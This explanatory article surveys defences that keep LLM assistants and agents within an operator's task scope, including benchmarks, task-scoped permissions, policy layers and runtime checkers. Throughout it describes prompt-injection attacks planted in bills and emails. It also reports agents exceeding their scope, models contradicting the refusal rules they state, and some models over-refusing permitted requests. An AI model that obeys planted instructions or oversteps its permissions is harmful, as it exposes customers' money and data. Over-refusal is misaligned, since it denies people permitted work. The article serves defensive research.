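*A* is the share of permitted questions that the assistant accepted, and *R* is the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised off-task questions. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 99.6% of permitted questions and refused 69.7% of plain off-task questions and 4.2% of disguised ones, so its *R* is 37.0 and its score is 53.9. An assistant that answered everything or refused everything would score zero.

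The table gives English results for a selection of models, including the best and worst open-weight ones.

| Model | Permitted, accepted | Plain, refused | Disguised, refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 82.1% | 99.5% | 93.1% | 88.6 |
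| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, reasoning version | 99.3% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 3.8 |

Most open-weight models handled disguised questions worse than plain ones. The 12 in the main comparison refused an average of 70% of plain questions but only 26% of disguised ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused disguised questions more often than plain ones, perhaps because the pressure in them looked like an attack.

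Lei and colleagues found mixed effects from reasoning, although they conclude that it makes models easier to fool. All five Qwen models with an optional reasoning mode scored lower with it on. The two Qwen models with a separate reasoning version scored much higher with that version, and the 30B model rose from 65.1 to 88.6. How a model was trained to reason may matter more than whether it reasons.

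Refusals also depended on the length of the system prompt. Llama 3.3 refused 18% of plain questions when given only the first of the prompt's eight paragraphs, 85% when given six, but 71% when given all eight. Going from one paragraph to eight raised Mistral 24B's refusals of disguised questions from 7% to 77%, but lowered its acceptance of permitted questions from 91% to 72%. An operator that lengthens a prompt to stop off-topic requests should therefore test it on permitted requests too.

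Answering one out-of-scope question also made the models more likely to answer another. Lei and colleagues gave an HR assistant a disguised question that its model had previously answered, then asked another out-of-scope question in the same conversation. Llama 3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% on plain questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% on disguised ones. Mistral still refused nearly all plain questions, but its refusal rate on disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%.

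Even a score of 97 wouldn't show whether the bank's assistant can separate explanations from recommendations, because the forbidden questions are exam questions on subjects such as anatomy and astronomy. In *COMPASS* (2026), Choi, Lee and colleagues built a test of 5,920 requests across eight industries from organisations' own lists of permitted and forbidden conduct. The 15 models handled permitted requests with over 95% accuracy, but the researchers report that they did substantially worse on forbidden ones.

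### Reminding the model of its task

Lei and colleagues also tried adding a short instruction after the user's message. In one version, they told the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then decide whether to answer. In the other, they told it to first restate the question in its simplest form, which should remove the disguise. The table shows the combined scores in English.

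| Model | No reminder | Return to system prompt | Restate the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.9 | 95.0 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 65.1 | 91.9 | 83.2 |
| Phi-4 15B | 70.3 | 86.8 | 88.6 |
| Mistral 24B | 80.0 | 88.7 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 | 89.0 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 | 71.4 | 83.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.8 | 51.2 | 57.5 |

These are large gains for a few added words, although restating the question makes the model generate more text. Both instructions also made the model write "Yes" or "No" before answering, and that explicit decision may explain part of the improvement.

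The reminder about the system prompt made some models refuse far too many permitted questions. Gemma accepted only 37% of them with the reminder, down from 74% without it. Mistral improved in English but accepted just 19% in Hindi. A bank that serves customers in several languages would have to test the reminder in each one.

When Lei and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 2,000 examples from ten assistants, Gemma's score fell from 63.8 to 58.2 and Qwen3 4B's fell from 50.9 to 8.9. Yunis and colleagues had trained each model for one fixed set of tasks, which is easier than teaching it to respect whatever scope a system prompt describes. Sreedhar and colleagues got good results from training across many scenarios, but their distractors came in the middle of conversations and were not disguised in that way.

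Activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's hidden states, raised scores by 3 to 17 points in small tests on three models. It requires searching for the right layer and strength for each model and assistant. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports similar results for models that handle images. Instructions alone produced almost no refusals of out-of-scope requests in some settings, and steering did better in most cases.

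### Later models and stated rules

The closed models in OffTopicEval date from 2025 or earlier. Tests of newer models have examined whether agents, which carry out a series of actions, stay within a stated scope. In *ScopeBench* (2026), eight models under pressure to reach a goal stayed within scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, though it scored only 10 points higher on capability. Across the eight, more capable models were not reliably better at staying within scope.

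Results for coding agents are more encouraging. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks each. With the original requests, Claude Code made out-of-scope changes in 13 tasks, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. When the researchers added a statement of what the user had authorised, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. Some of the earlier violations may have come from unclear limits. But clear limits may not be enough when breaking them would help an agent reach its goal, as in *ScopeBench*.

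Asking a model about its limits is a poor substitute for testing it. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) compared four models' stated safety rules for 45 categories of harm with their behaviour. On average, behaviour matched the stated rule 25% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B and 80% for OpenAI's o4-mini, though o4-mini gave no clear rule for 29% of categories. In most mismatches, the model had said it would always refuse but then complied. The audit covered harm rather than an operator's tasks, and one of the four models also served as the judge.

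### Should a model ever be the policy engine?

Phil Windley, who has written a book on authorisation, argues in *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* that prompts shouldn't be used to control access. His reason is that a prompt can describe what the operator wants the model to do but can't guarantee what it is allowed to do. Windley thinks code should settle access before the prompt exists, so he sees an access rule inside the prompt as a sign that enforcement comes too late.

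*Policy Authoring and Analysis with AI* (2025), Windley's follow-up, suggests using models to explain existing policy rules and find edge cases, while code continues to control access. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* supports the same division, advising operators to treat the model as an untrusted actor because nobody can guarantee its decisions in advance and it doesn't reliably distinguish commands from data.

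The measurements support AWS's advice, although AWS is promoting its own product. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest on OffTopicEval but still failed to refuse about one in 20 out-of-scope questions. The bank could accept that rate when customers ask for poems, but not when they ask to see someone else's balance.

The reply to Windley is that fixed rules can test only facts the software already has, but some policies depend on what a person means, as with the bank's rule on investment advice or the requests Cisneros-Velarde studied.

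Windley objects that models are not deterministic, so they may decide the same case differently each time. Consistency alone wouldn't solve the bank's problem, since the Databricks keyword function lets the index-fund question through every time. The main evidence for applying the advice rule is the customer's wording, so the customer can influence the decision whether code or a model makes it.

Windley is right about rules that code can check against records, such as who holds an account, and the reply is right about rules that depend on meaning, such as whether a message asks for advice.

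Some rules need both. Suppose the bank offers personal advice only to customers who have signed an advisory contract:

*permit = contract signed OR request is not for advice*

Code can check whether a customer has a contract, but a model has to recognise the advice. If the model misses it, a customer without a contract gets advice they shouldn't have. If the model mistakes an explanation for advice, the customer is refused unnecessarily. Neither error exposes an account or moves money, as long as the model's label cannot override a refusal based on the bank's records.

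## Deriving tool permissions from the task

Suppose a customer writes to the bank's assistant, "My landlord forwarded a bill for the boiler. Please pay it and let him know." Paying a bill is a permitted task, so a check on the prompt lets the request through. Nobody knows yet whom the assistant will pay, how much, or what else it will do after reading the bill. The bill might contain a line saying the plumber's bank details have changed, or an instruction to send the customer's statements to an outside address. Security researchers call such planted instructions *prompt injection*.

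An assistant with tools also chooses how to complete its task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It could process the records itself or send them to an outside service, but permission to read the records doesn't include permission to send them anywhere. Accepting or refusing the prompt can't allow one method and block the other, because the assistant hasn't chosen between them yet.

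Once the bank has recognised the task, however, it can decide in advance what the assistant may access or change. To pay the boiler bill, the assistant needs to read one message, look up one payee, make one payment and send one reply. It doesn't need to change the customer's postal address. If the bank's systems accept only the calls that this task needs, a planted instruction to change the address fails even if the model follows it. Thomas and Sandhu proposed such task-scoped permissions for workflow systems.

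### A set of tools for each task type

The simplest method is to look up the tools from the task label. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, built a system called AgentWarden to do this for OpenClaw, which by default gives every session at least 15 tools, including one that runs commands on the computer. They measure the excess with a ratio:

*skill economy ratio = tools used / tools available*

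A session that summarises a document with one of 15 tools scores 0.067. AgentWarden reads the user's first message and assigns one of six task types, each with its own tools:

| Task type | Tools |
|---|---|
| Summarising | Read files, retrieve memory, search the web |
| Reading files | Read files, retrieve memory |
| Web research | Search the web, fetch pages, read files |
| Writing code | Read, write and edit files |
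| Email | Read files, send messages |
| Unknown | Read files, search the web, retrieve memory |

If the classifier's confidence is below 0.7, the session counts as unknown and the assistant can only read. This happened in about 12% of sessions. AgentWarden shows the model only the permitted tools and blocks the others in the software's settings, so a model that guesses the name of a hidden tool still can't use it.

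Read-only access is a cautious default for an assistant that edits files, but less so for a bank's assistant. The bank's assistant could still open the brother's account in response to an unrecognised request, and most of the violations Zhao and Lin recorded were forbidden reads. The bank would do better to limit unrecognised requests to public information.

In a test on 100 tasks, AgentWarden cut the average number of available tools from 13.0 to 4.5. It was much less effective against prompt injection, which was tested on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 tasks, such as paying bills and booking travel, in which attackers plant instructions in the material the assistant reads. AgentWarden lowered the share of successful attacks only from 90.3% to 88.9%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 90.7% to 89.7%.

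Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks arrive in the results of tool calls, whereas AgentWarden controls the calls themselves. This explanation is incomplete, because most of the attacks still need a tool call to do harm. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, found that tool lists written separately for each AgentDojo task would rule out 83% to 87% of the attacks. AgentWarden's six broad task types probably left available many tools that the tasks didn't need.

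AgentWarden was also meant to learn the smallest useful tool set through reinforcement learning, in which software tries different choices and shifts towards those that earn a reward:

*reward = task success − 0.3 × (1 − skill economy ratio) − 5 × blocked calls*

A policy gets a perfect ratio if it offers a single tool and the assistant uses it. In production tests, both trained versions offered only memory search for every type of task, and AgentWarden had to fall back on handwritten lists. Sidik and Rokach attribute this to the training simulation, in which the assistant always used a fixed fraction of the tools it had. A bank with a few dozen tools could write the lists by hand.

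### Limits on how much the assistant does

A tool list doesn't limit how often the assistant uses each tool. An assistant that may prepare transfers under $500 could prepare fifty of them. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) adds limits based on past sessions. A language model sorts past requests into categories, which for AgentDojo's banking tasks are reviewing accounts, making payments, managing profiles and a fallback for everything else. Each category permits the tools that its past sessions used. It also limits how many tool calls the assistant can make, how many of those calls can change something or contact a third party, and how many tokens it can use.

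RATION sets each limit at the 95th percentile of past harmless sessions. Suppose 95% of the bank's past payment sessions needed six tool calls or fewer. At the seventh call, RATION holds the call, prompts the model to reconsider, and raises the limit by half, to nine. Blocking the call would be too harsh, since about one in 20 harmless sessions exceeds the limit. RATION does block calls to tools outside the category's list and calls that break a condition in the request, such as "at most $200".

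RATION gives a request that fits no category every tool and the highest limits of any category, the reverse of AgentWarden's default. Outside text can't trigger this fallback, because RATION chooses the category from the user's request alone. But a customer with an unusual request would get more freedom than one with an ordinary request, which is a poor default for an operator that wants to restrict tasks.

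Du and colleagues switched on the controls one at a time and measured the share of attacks that succeeded on two benchmarks, AgentDyn and the telecom part of DTap.

| Controls in force | DTap telecom | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Conditions in the request on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Plus totals stated in the request | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Plus the category's tool list | 6.4% | 5.9% |
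| Plus limits from past sessions | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Details in the request, such as a named recipient, provided most of the protection, and the task categories added little. When Du and colleagues replaced the categories with a single policy for each domain, attack success rose only to 7.5% and 2.1%. On the telecom tasks, the full system used about a third more tokens than an unprotected assistant and completed nearly as many harmless tasks. However, its past sessions came from the same benchmarks as the test tasks, so past sessions might be a poorer guide for a bank with more varied requests.

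### A policy written for one request

If the details of the request do most of the work, it makes sense to write a new policy for each request. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, built a system called Conseca that does this in five steps:

1. The user sends a request. Conseca adds *trusted context*, meaning information that the developer has judged safe from attackers. In the prototype, this includes the user's name, the date, email addresses and the names of files, but not the contents of emails or files.
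2. A language model reads the request, the trusted context, the tools' documentation and a few example policies. For each tool, it writes whether the assistant may use it, any conditions on the call, and a reason in plain English.
3. The user can approve the policy before work starts, if the developer has chosen to ask.
4. The assistant proposes an action, and ordinary code compares it with the policy.
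5. A permitted action runs. If the code denies an action, the assistant receives the reason and can try something else. It gives up after repeated failures.

In one example, Alice asks the assistant to answer her urgent work emails. The policy forbids deleting email. It permits sending email if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent". The stated reason is that the recipient must be one of the known users at work, but the condition accepts any address at work.com. It also accepts outside addresses such as "bob@work.com.example.net", because it doesn't check how the address ends. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to catch mismatches like this one between a rule and its stated reason.

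The policy writer receives only trusted context because anyone who can influence the policy can give the assistant new permissions. In one test, an employee's email contained an instruction to forward all messages about urgent security problems. The unprotected assistant forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. Conseca's code blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the assistant to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

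*Trident* (2026) reports further evidence from a test of Progent, an earlier system whose policy writer also reads tool results. Nearly all of the 45 tasks in the test depended on an email, page or file that the attacker had altered. When the user approved every policy update, 7.0% to 41.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. In 5.8% to 11.9% of attacked runs, the attack succeeded without the user seeing a request that showed the harmful action.

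An isolated policy writer has to predict which tools a task will require, and it can't do so for a request like "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". On 20 tasks that Tsai and Bagdasarian wrote themselves, the assistant completed an average of 12.0 with Conseca and 14.0 with no policy. It completed 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with one that forbade all changes. The test is small and used an old model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it shows little more than that the method can work.

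Excluding all outside text is also stricter than necessary, because some parts of an action can safely come from it. The amount has to come from the boiler bill, but the account number shouldn't. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) assigns each part of a permission to one of four sources: the user, the workflow instructions, the tool's description, or data found during the task. The permission expires after use, and code rejects it if any part came from the wrong source. In preliminary tests on recorded events, the code accepted 94% of the events it should have denied when it treated all four sources as equally trustworthy.

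### Rules that remember earlier steps

Tiffany and colleagues, who include both of Conseca's creators, argue that a policy that judges each call separately still permits too much. Their example is the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". The assistant needs one tool to list transactions and another to send money, but a tool list that permits both would let it send any amount to anyone. The policy writer can't specify the right recipient and amount in advance, because the assistant learns them only by reading the transactions.

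Sapien's policies can refer to what has already happened. For the refund, the policy is roughly:

*list transactions → send money (to a sender in that list, for the amount that sender paid)*

The assistant can't send money before it has read the list, and the list then determines whom it may pay. Policies can also allow alternative or repeated steps, or let two parts of a task proceed in any order. If code can't test a condition, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the policy can have a language model answer a yes-or-no question about it. An attacker who fools that model gains little, because the code still enforces the other conditions.

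For some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", the assistant has to read a document to find out what to do. Sapien leaves a gap in the policy, lets the assistant fetch the list, and then has the policy writer fill the gap from its contents. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the choice to the list, as if the user had pasted it into the request. This is reasonable for a list that the user wrote, but it would be dangerous for the boiler bill, which somebody else wrote and the landlord forwarded.

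To test security, the researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the assistant's model. They then checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The table shows the share of attacks that each kind of policy ruled out on AgentDojo and on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks and more than 600 tools.

| Test | Tool list | Sapien |
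|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 23–35% | 63–85% |
| Toolathlon, all 108 tasks, one model | 32% | 65% |

The tool lists did badly on Toolathlon because the attacks there used tools that the tasks also needed. The bank has the same problem, since an attacker who wants the customer's money needs the same payment tool the customer does. Most of the attacks Sapien permitted depended on the meaning of a text, such as a false statement in a report the assistant was supposed to write.

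These policies slightly reduce the number of tasks an assistant completes. Assistants with Sapien finished one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than unprotected ones, and 43 of 80 Toolathlon runs compared with 45. The delay is a bigger drawback. Writing a policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model, and a customer who wants to pay a bill is unlikely to wait that long. On the longer Toolathlon tasks, Sapien raised the average total time from 548 to 679 seconds, which matters less for work that runs in the background.

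### One payment through three layers

Conseca and Sapien both treat the user's request as the source of the assistant's authority. A customer who asked for their brother's balance could therefore get a policy that permits opening the brother's account. Tiffany and colleagues state that Sapien isn't meant to judge the request itself. A bank needs rules of its own that no request can override, and *Trident* makes room for them by dividing the policy into three layers:

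- The **root policy** applies to every task. An administrator writes it before the assistant goes into service, and neither the user nor the assistant can change it.
- The **task ceiling** is the most that this task should need. A language model writes it from the user's request, the root policy and the tools' definitions.
- The **current task policy** is what the assistant may do now, and it changes as the task proceeds.

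Before the assistant starts, code checks that each layer fits inside the one above:

*calls permitted at the start ⊆ calls within the ceiling ⊆ calls within the root policy*

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on its left is also included on its right.

For the boiler bill, suppose the bank's root policy permits reading the customer's own messages, paying less than $500 to a payee on file, and writing to payees on file. The landlord, the plumber and an electricity company are all on file. The ceiling for this task is one such payment and one message to the landlord. At the start, the current policy permits only reading the landlord's message and replying to him. It permits no payment yet, because the software hasn't identified who sent the bill.

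The administrator has also written a template, "one payment under $500 to account X, where X comes from a payee record". When the assistant looks up the plumber, the software replaces X with the account number from the bank's records. The current policy then permits one payment to that account, and making the payment uses up the permission. The table shows what happens to five possible actions after the lookup.

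| Proposed action | Root policy | Task ceiling | Current policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the landlord's message | Permits | Permits | Permits | Runs |
| Pay the plumber's account on file the $180 on the bill | Permits | Permits | Permits | Runs |
| Pay $180 to a new account number in the bill | Forbids | Not needed | Not needed | Denied |
| Pay $180 to the electricity company instead | Permits | Permits | Has no such rule | Customer decides |
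| Pay the plumber a further $60 that the bill requests | Permits | Allows only one payment | Already used | Customer decides |

The customer can approve either of the last two payments once, but can't approve the new account number because the root policy forbids it. The operator's own rules therefore belong in the root policy. If that policy allows access only to accounts the customer holds, a request for the brother's balance fails even if the lower layers permit it.

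Trident also separates the work among three language models. One plans the actions but never reads the bill. Another reads the bill but has no tools, and mostly gives the planner answers from a fixed list, such as which payee on file sent it. The third writes the policy and sees neither the bill nor the planner's proposals. A false statement in the bill can still change an answer, so Trident counts the answers in bits. A yes or no costs one bit, and a choice among three payees costs log₂ 3, or about 1.58. With separate budgets of *β* bits for answers and *σ* bits for signals such as failed calls, the attacker can produce at most this many different courses of action:

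*2^(β + σ)*

This limit is weak in practice. A typical run used at least 24 bits in total, enough to choose among nearly 17 million courses of action, and the budgets never ran out in the main tests. The policy, the separation of the models and the user's review provided the protection. A forged bill could still list the wrong payee on file or an amount of $499, since no bank record shows what the boiler repair should cost. The customer could reduce that risk by writing "up to $200", which the policy writer can turn into a lower limit.

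The next table gives results for the 45 tasks used to test Progent. The attack figures for Trident assume a user who approves everything.

| Model | Attacks succeed, no defence | Attacks succeed, Trident | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.1% | 4.1% | 20.2% | 54.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.5% | 4.8% | 23.3% | 55.2% |
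| Gemma 4 31B | 26.0% | 3.9% | 68.1% | 74.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9% | 3.4% | 58.9% | 64.4% |

No attack succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Real users would probably do worse. Trident asked for approval about once per run, and more than nine in ten requests showed no attack, so users could easily fall into the habit of approving requests.

Protection also made the assistants less useful when there was no attack. With GPT-4.1, Trident completed 60.7% of tasks in that setting, while the unprotected assistant completed about 86%. Trident did worst when the choice of actions depended on outside text, completing 22% to 41% of those tasks under attack. Each run cost $0.10 to $0.24, compared with at most $0.045 without protection. Those costs might be acceptable for a payment but would be hard to justify for a question about branch opening hours.

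### Choosing among policies written in advance

Trident's policy writer can select and narrow payment templates but can't invent them. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses selection for the whole policy. It controls assistants that operate a web browser. A click has no fixed meaning, so the system checks the messages the browser sends to the website, such as the one that places an order. The website's developers describe these messages and write a set of policies, for example "allow a purchase up to a given amount". A language model reads the user's request, picks the smallest set of policies that covers it, and fills in the amount. The user then confirms the choice.

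Meng and colleagues tested this on 209 requests about shopping, travel and software projects. GPT-5.1 picked exactly the right set for 201 requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 204 and Claude Opus 4.5 for 207, and each model was right more than 94% of the time in every category. Filling in values was harder, and the models got both the policies and the values right for 26 to 31 of the 32 shopping requests that needed values.

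The mistakes were of three kinds:

- **Confusing two objects.** A user wanted to add a sofa costing under $300 to a wishlist. The model chose a policy for adding items to the shopping cart, apparently because that policy mentioned a price limit.
- **Permitting too much.** When a user asks for a new GitHub repository, a model may also grant permission to change optional settings that the request didn't mention.
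- **Permitting too little.** A user wanted to create a board on a shopping site and then rename it. The model granted permission to create the board but not to rename it.

These scores are probably higher than a bank should expect. Meng and colleagues rewrote the requests to be clear and realistic, and designed the policies so that there was always one smallest correct choice. The system is supposed to grant no access when a request doesn't name a website, but the models sometimes guessed one. For instance, a request about a Sony television's product page often led them to choose sony.com. The checks were fast, adding 7% to 15% to page load times.

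### When the software misreads the task

Enforcing permissions is easier than getting them right. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) tested enforcement by recording what a model requested after reading a planted instruction, then sending the identical request to a service under different permissions. Reusing the request ensures that one set of permissions doesn't look better only because the model happened to behave better that time. The test covered five small models and 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments.

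Under a broad permission, the service carried out harmful requests in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases, depending on the model. Under three versions of a task-scoped permission, it carried out none, and it didn't refuse any request that the task allowed. The zero is less impressive than it looks, because Hagverdiyev counts an action as harmful only when two things are true:

*harm = the request is outside the task's permissions AND the service carries it out*

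If a service enforces the task's permissions correctly, the second condition is false whenever the first is true, so the test confirms that the enforcement code worked. Hagverdiyev also wrote the permissions for every task by hand, so the software never had to infer what the user wanted.

If a model at the bank chose the right policy for 96% of requests, 40 in every 1,000 would run under the wrong one, and the code would enforce the wrong policies as strictly as the right ones. Some of the wrong policies would be too narrow. In one of Sapien's tests, the policy required a booking at "London Luxury Hotel", as the user had written, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury", so the code blocked the correct booking. An assistant often can't work around such a mistake, and 11 of the 20 AgentDojo tasks in which Tiffany and colleagues recorded a denial ended in failure.

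Policies that are too broad are harder to notice. If the policy writer misreads "check whether I can afford the boiler bill" as an instruction to pay it, the payment matches the policy and the log shows no violation. The root policy limits the damage because it allows only payments under $500 to a payee on file. Asking the customer to confirm the policy would catch this mistake, because the customer doesn't want the payment. Confirmation wouldn't protect the bank's own rules in the same way, since a customer who wants to see his brother's balance has no reason to object to a policy that allows it.

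## Checking actions and answers while the task runs

If the software misreads "check whether I can afford the boiler bill" as an instruction to pay, the bank can still catch the mistake just before the payment runs. A checker can compare the payment call with what the customer wrote. It can also use the payee, the amount and everything the assistant has read, none of which was available when the software set the permissions.

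### Task Shield

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Task Shield*, built a checker that tests whether each step serves something the user requested, instead of whether it looks harmful. They designed it to stop prompt injection. It works in three steps:

1. **Extract the instructions.** A language model lists every instruction in each message, including any buried in other text. It rewrites questions as instructions, so "How much is the boiler bill?" becomes "Find the amount of the boiler bill." The user's instructions go on a list of goals. Instructions in the assistant's messages, its tool calls and the text that tools return go on to the next step.
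2. **Score them.** The model scores each instruction against each goal. A score of 1 means that it does what the user asked, 0 means that it contributes nothing, and scores in between cover useful preparation, such as looking up a payee.
3. **Respond to a mismatch.** Task Shield stops a tool call that serves no goal. It tells the assistant which instruction failed, warns of the risk and repeats the user's goals, and the assistant can then try again. If the instruction came from a tool's output, the assistant receives the output with a warning attached.

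For an instruction *e* and goals *t₁* to *tₙ*, Task Shield adds up the scores:

*S(e) = s(e, t₁) + … + s(e, tₙ)*

The check flags an action only if its total score is zero. Jia and colleagues chose graded scores because a model limited to yes or no answers sometimes rejected legitimate preparatory steps. The drawback is that an action can pass with only a very weak connection to the task. Sending the customer's statements to a stranger should score 0, but sending them to the plumber "to confirm the payment" might score 0.1 and pass.

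The table shows AgentDojo results for the strongest of three attacks. The first figure in each pair is without Task Shield and the second is with it.

| Model | Attacks succeed | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.7% → 2.1% | 50.1% → 69.8% | 69.1% → 73.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.2% → 2.2% | 49.9% → 54.5% | 68.0% → 68.0% |

With both models, banking had the highest remaining attack rate of the four areas tested, at 6.3%.

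The checks are slow. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, they raised GPT-4o mini's median time per conversation from 6 to 63 seconds, and a quarter of conversations took at least 196 seconds. Checking only the text that tools returned took 19 seconds and still cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 57.1% to 4.8%, while the full system cut it to 1.0%. A bank might accept the higher attack rate in exchange for faster responses on low-value tasks.

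Both models date from 2024, and the researchers ran each task once. A later evaluation in *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) leaves out Task Shield but shows how much such figures can vary between tests. With no defence in place, AgentDojo attacks succeeded 3.1% to 6.9% of the time against three newer models and 3.6% of the time against GPT-4o mini, compared with 27.2% for GPT-4o mini in the Task Shield test. The attacks or the set-up must have differed, so the newer models' low rates are weak evidence that models have become harder to fool, and Task Shield's 2.1% can't be compared directly with the later results.

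Task Shield also takes its goals only from the user, so it has the same gap as Conseca and Sapien. Jia and colleagues note that an operator's system prompt could supply goals too, but they did not test this. As tested, Task Shield would give a score of 1 to a request to open the brother's account.

### ActGov

ActGov, published in September 2026, checks each proposed call against fixed rules. Software first turns the call and its circumstances into a record of facts, each with a limited set of possible values. Suppose the boiler bill contains hidden text telling the assistant to delete the landlord's message, and the assistant proposes to do so. The record would include these facts:

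| Fact | Where it comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Does the action delete something? | The tool's specification | Yes |
| Does the task call for a deletion? | Permissions derived from the user's request | No |
| Where did the target come from? | A language model, choosing from a fixed list | Untrusted text |

Ordinary code then applies the rules, including this one:

*deny = the action deletes something AND the task does not call for a deletion*

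The language model helps fill in the record but doesn't make the decision. Other rules deny any action that falls outside the task's permissions or whose target came from planted text. Some require a person's approval, for example when the assistant made up a recipient. One rule blocks an assistant from reading the account balance before paying a bill unless the task requires it, which would prevent some of the unnecessary reads that Zhao and Lin recorded.

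For the main tests, GPT-5.5 drafted the rules from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and known attacks, and people reviewed the drafts. ActGov uses a set of rules only if a solver finds no combination of facts under which the rules would permit something that a safety requirement forbids. This check shows that the rules are consistent with the requirements, but not that the language model filled in the record correctly.

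Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, where legitimate tasks more often depend on instructions from third parties. In each pair of figures, the first is without ActGov and the second is with it.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks succeed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-flash | 6.9% → 0% | 85.7% → 71.4% |
| AgentDojo, MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.1% → 0% | 85.7% → 73.5% |
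| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 3.6% → 0% | 65.3% → 61.2% |
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.6-flash | 4.6% → 0.4% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| AgentDyn, MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.6% → 0.4% | 65.0% → 61.7% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 11.1% → 0.7% | 46.7% → 43.3% |

With DeepSeek on AgentDyn, ActGov reduced successful attacks from 24 to 2 out of 280, but it also reduced completed harmless tasks from 46 to 36 out of 60. If attacks on the bank are rare, customers would notice the lost tasks far more often than the prevented attacks.

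The rules also depend heavily on the tasks used to write them. When the researchers applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but DeepSeek completed only 10.0% of harmless tasks. With the AgentDyn rules on AgentDojo, it completed 22.4%. A bank that added mortgages to its assistant would have to extend the rules first, or almost all mortgage requests would fail.

Human review may also matter. Without it, and with fewer rounds of refinement and less training data, DeepSeek completed 28% to 53% of AgentDyn's harmless tasks, depending on which model wrote the rules.

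### Two commercial checkers

Microsoft's Task Adherence check is designed to catch the kind of mistake in the boiler example. In one of Microsoft's examples, an employee types "I want to know how much annual leave I have left", and the agent plans to call a tool that books leave. Task Adherence detects that the employee only asked for information. In another, someone asks for a draft email and the agent plans to send it.

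The operator's software sends Task Adherence the conversation, the planned tool call and descriptions of the available tools. Task Adherence returns true or false, with a reason if it finds a problem, and the operator decides what to do next. *Keeping Agents on Track*, the announcement on Microsoft's blog, says the check also considers the developer's system instructions (katelynrothney, 2025). However, the documentation lists only users, assistants and tools as possible roles for a message, with no role for system instructions. A bank that expects the check to apply its own rules should therefore test that it does.

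Google Cloud has a similar product, semantic governance policies, which was in preview in November 2026. A gateway intercepts each tool call that the agent's model proposes and sends it to a judge model, along with the conversation and the operator's plain-English rules. The judge checks whether the call matches the user's request and obeys the rules. If the call fails either check, it doesn't run and the agent receives a denial message.

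*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of an assistant for a finance team. The team's rule allows unreleased results to go only to company addresses, so it permits an email to the controller and blocks one to an outside investor. The assistant then reads a document containing a hidden instruction to delete some drafts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

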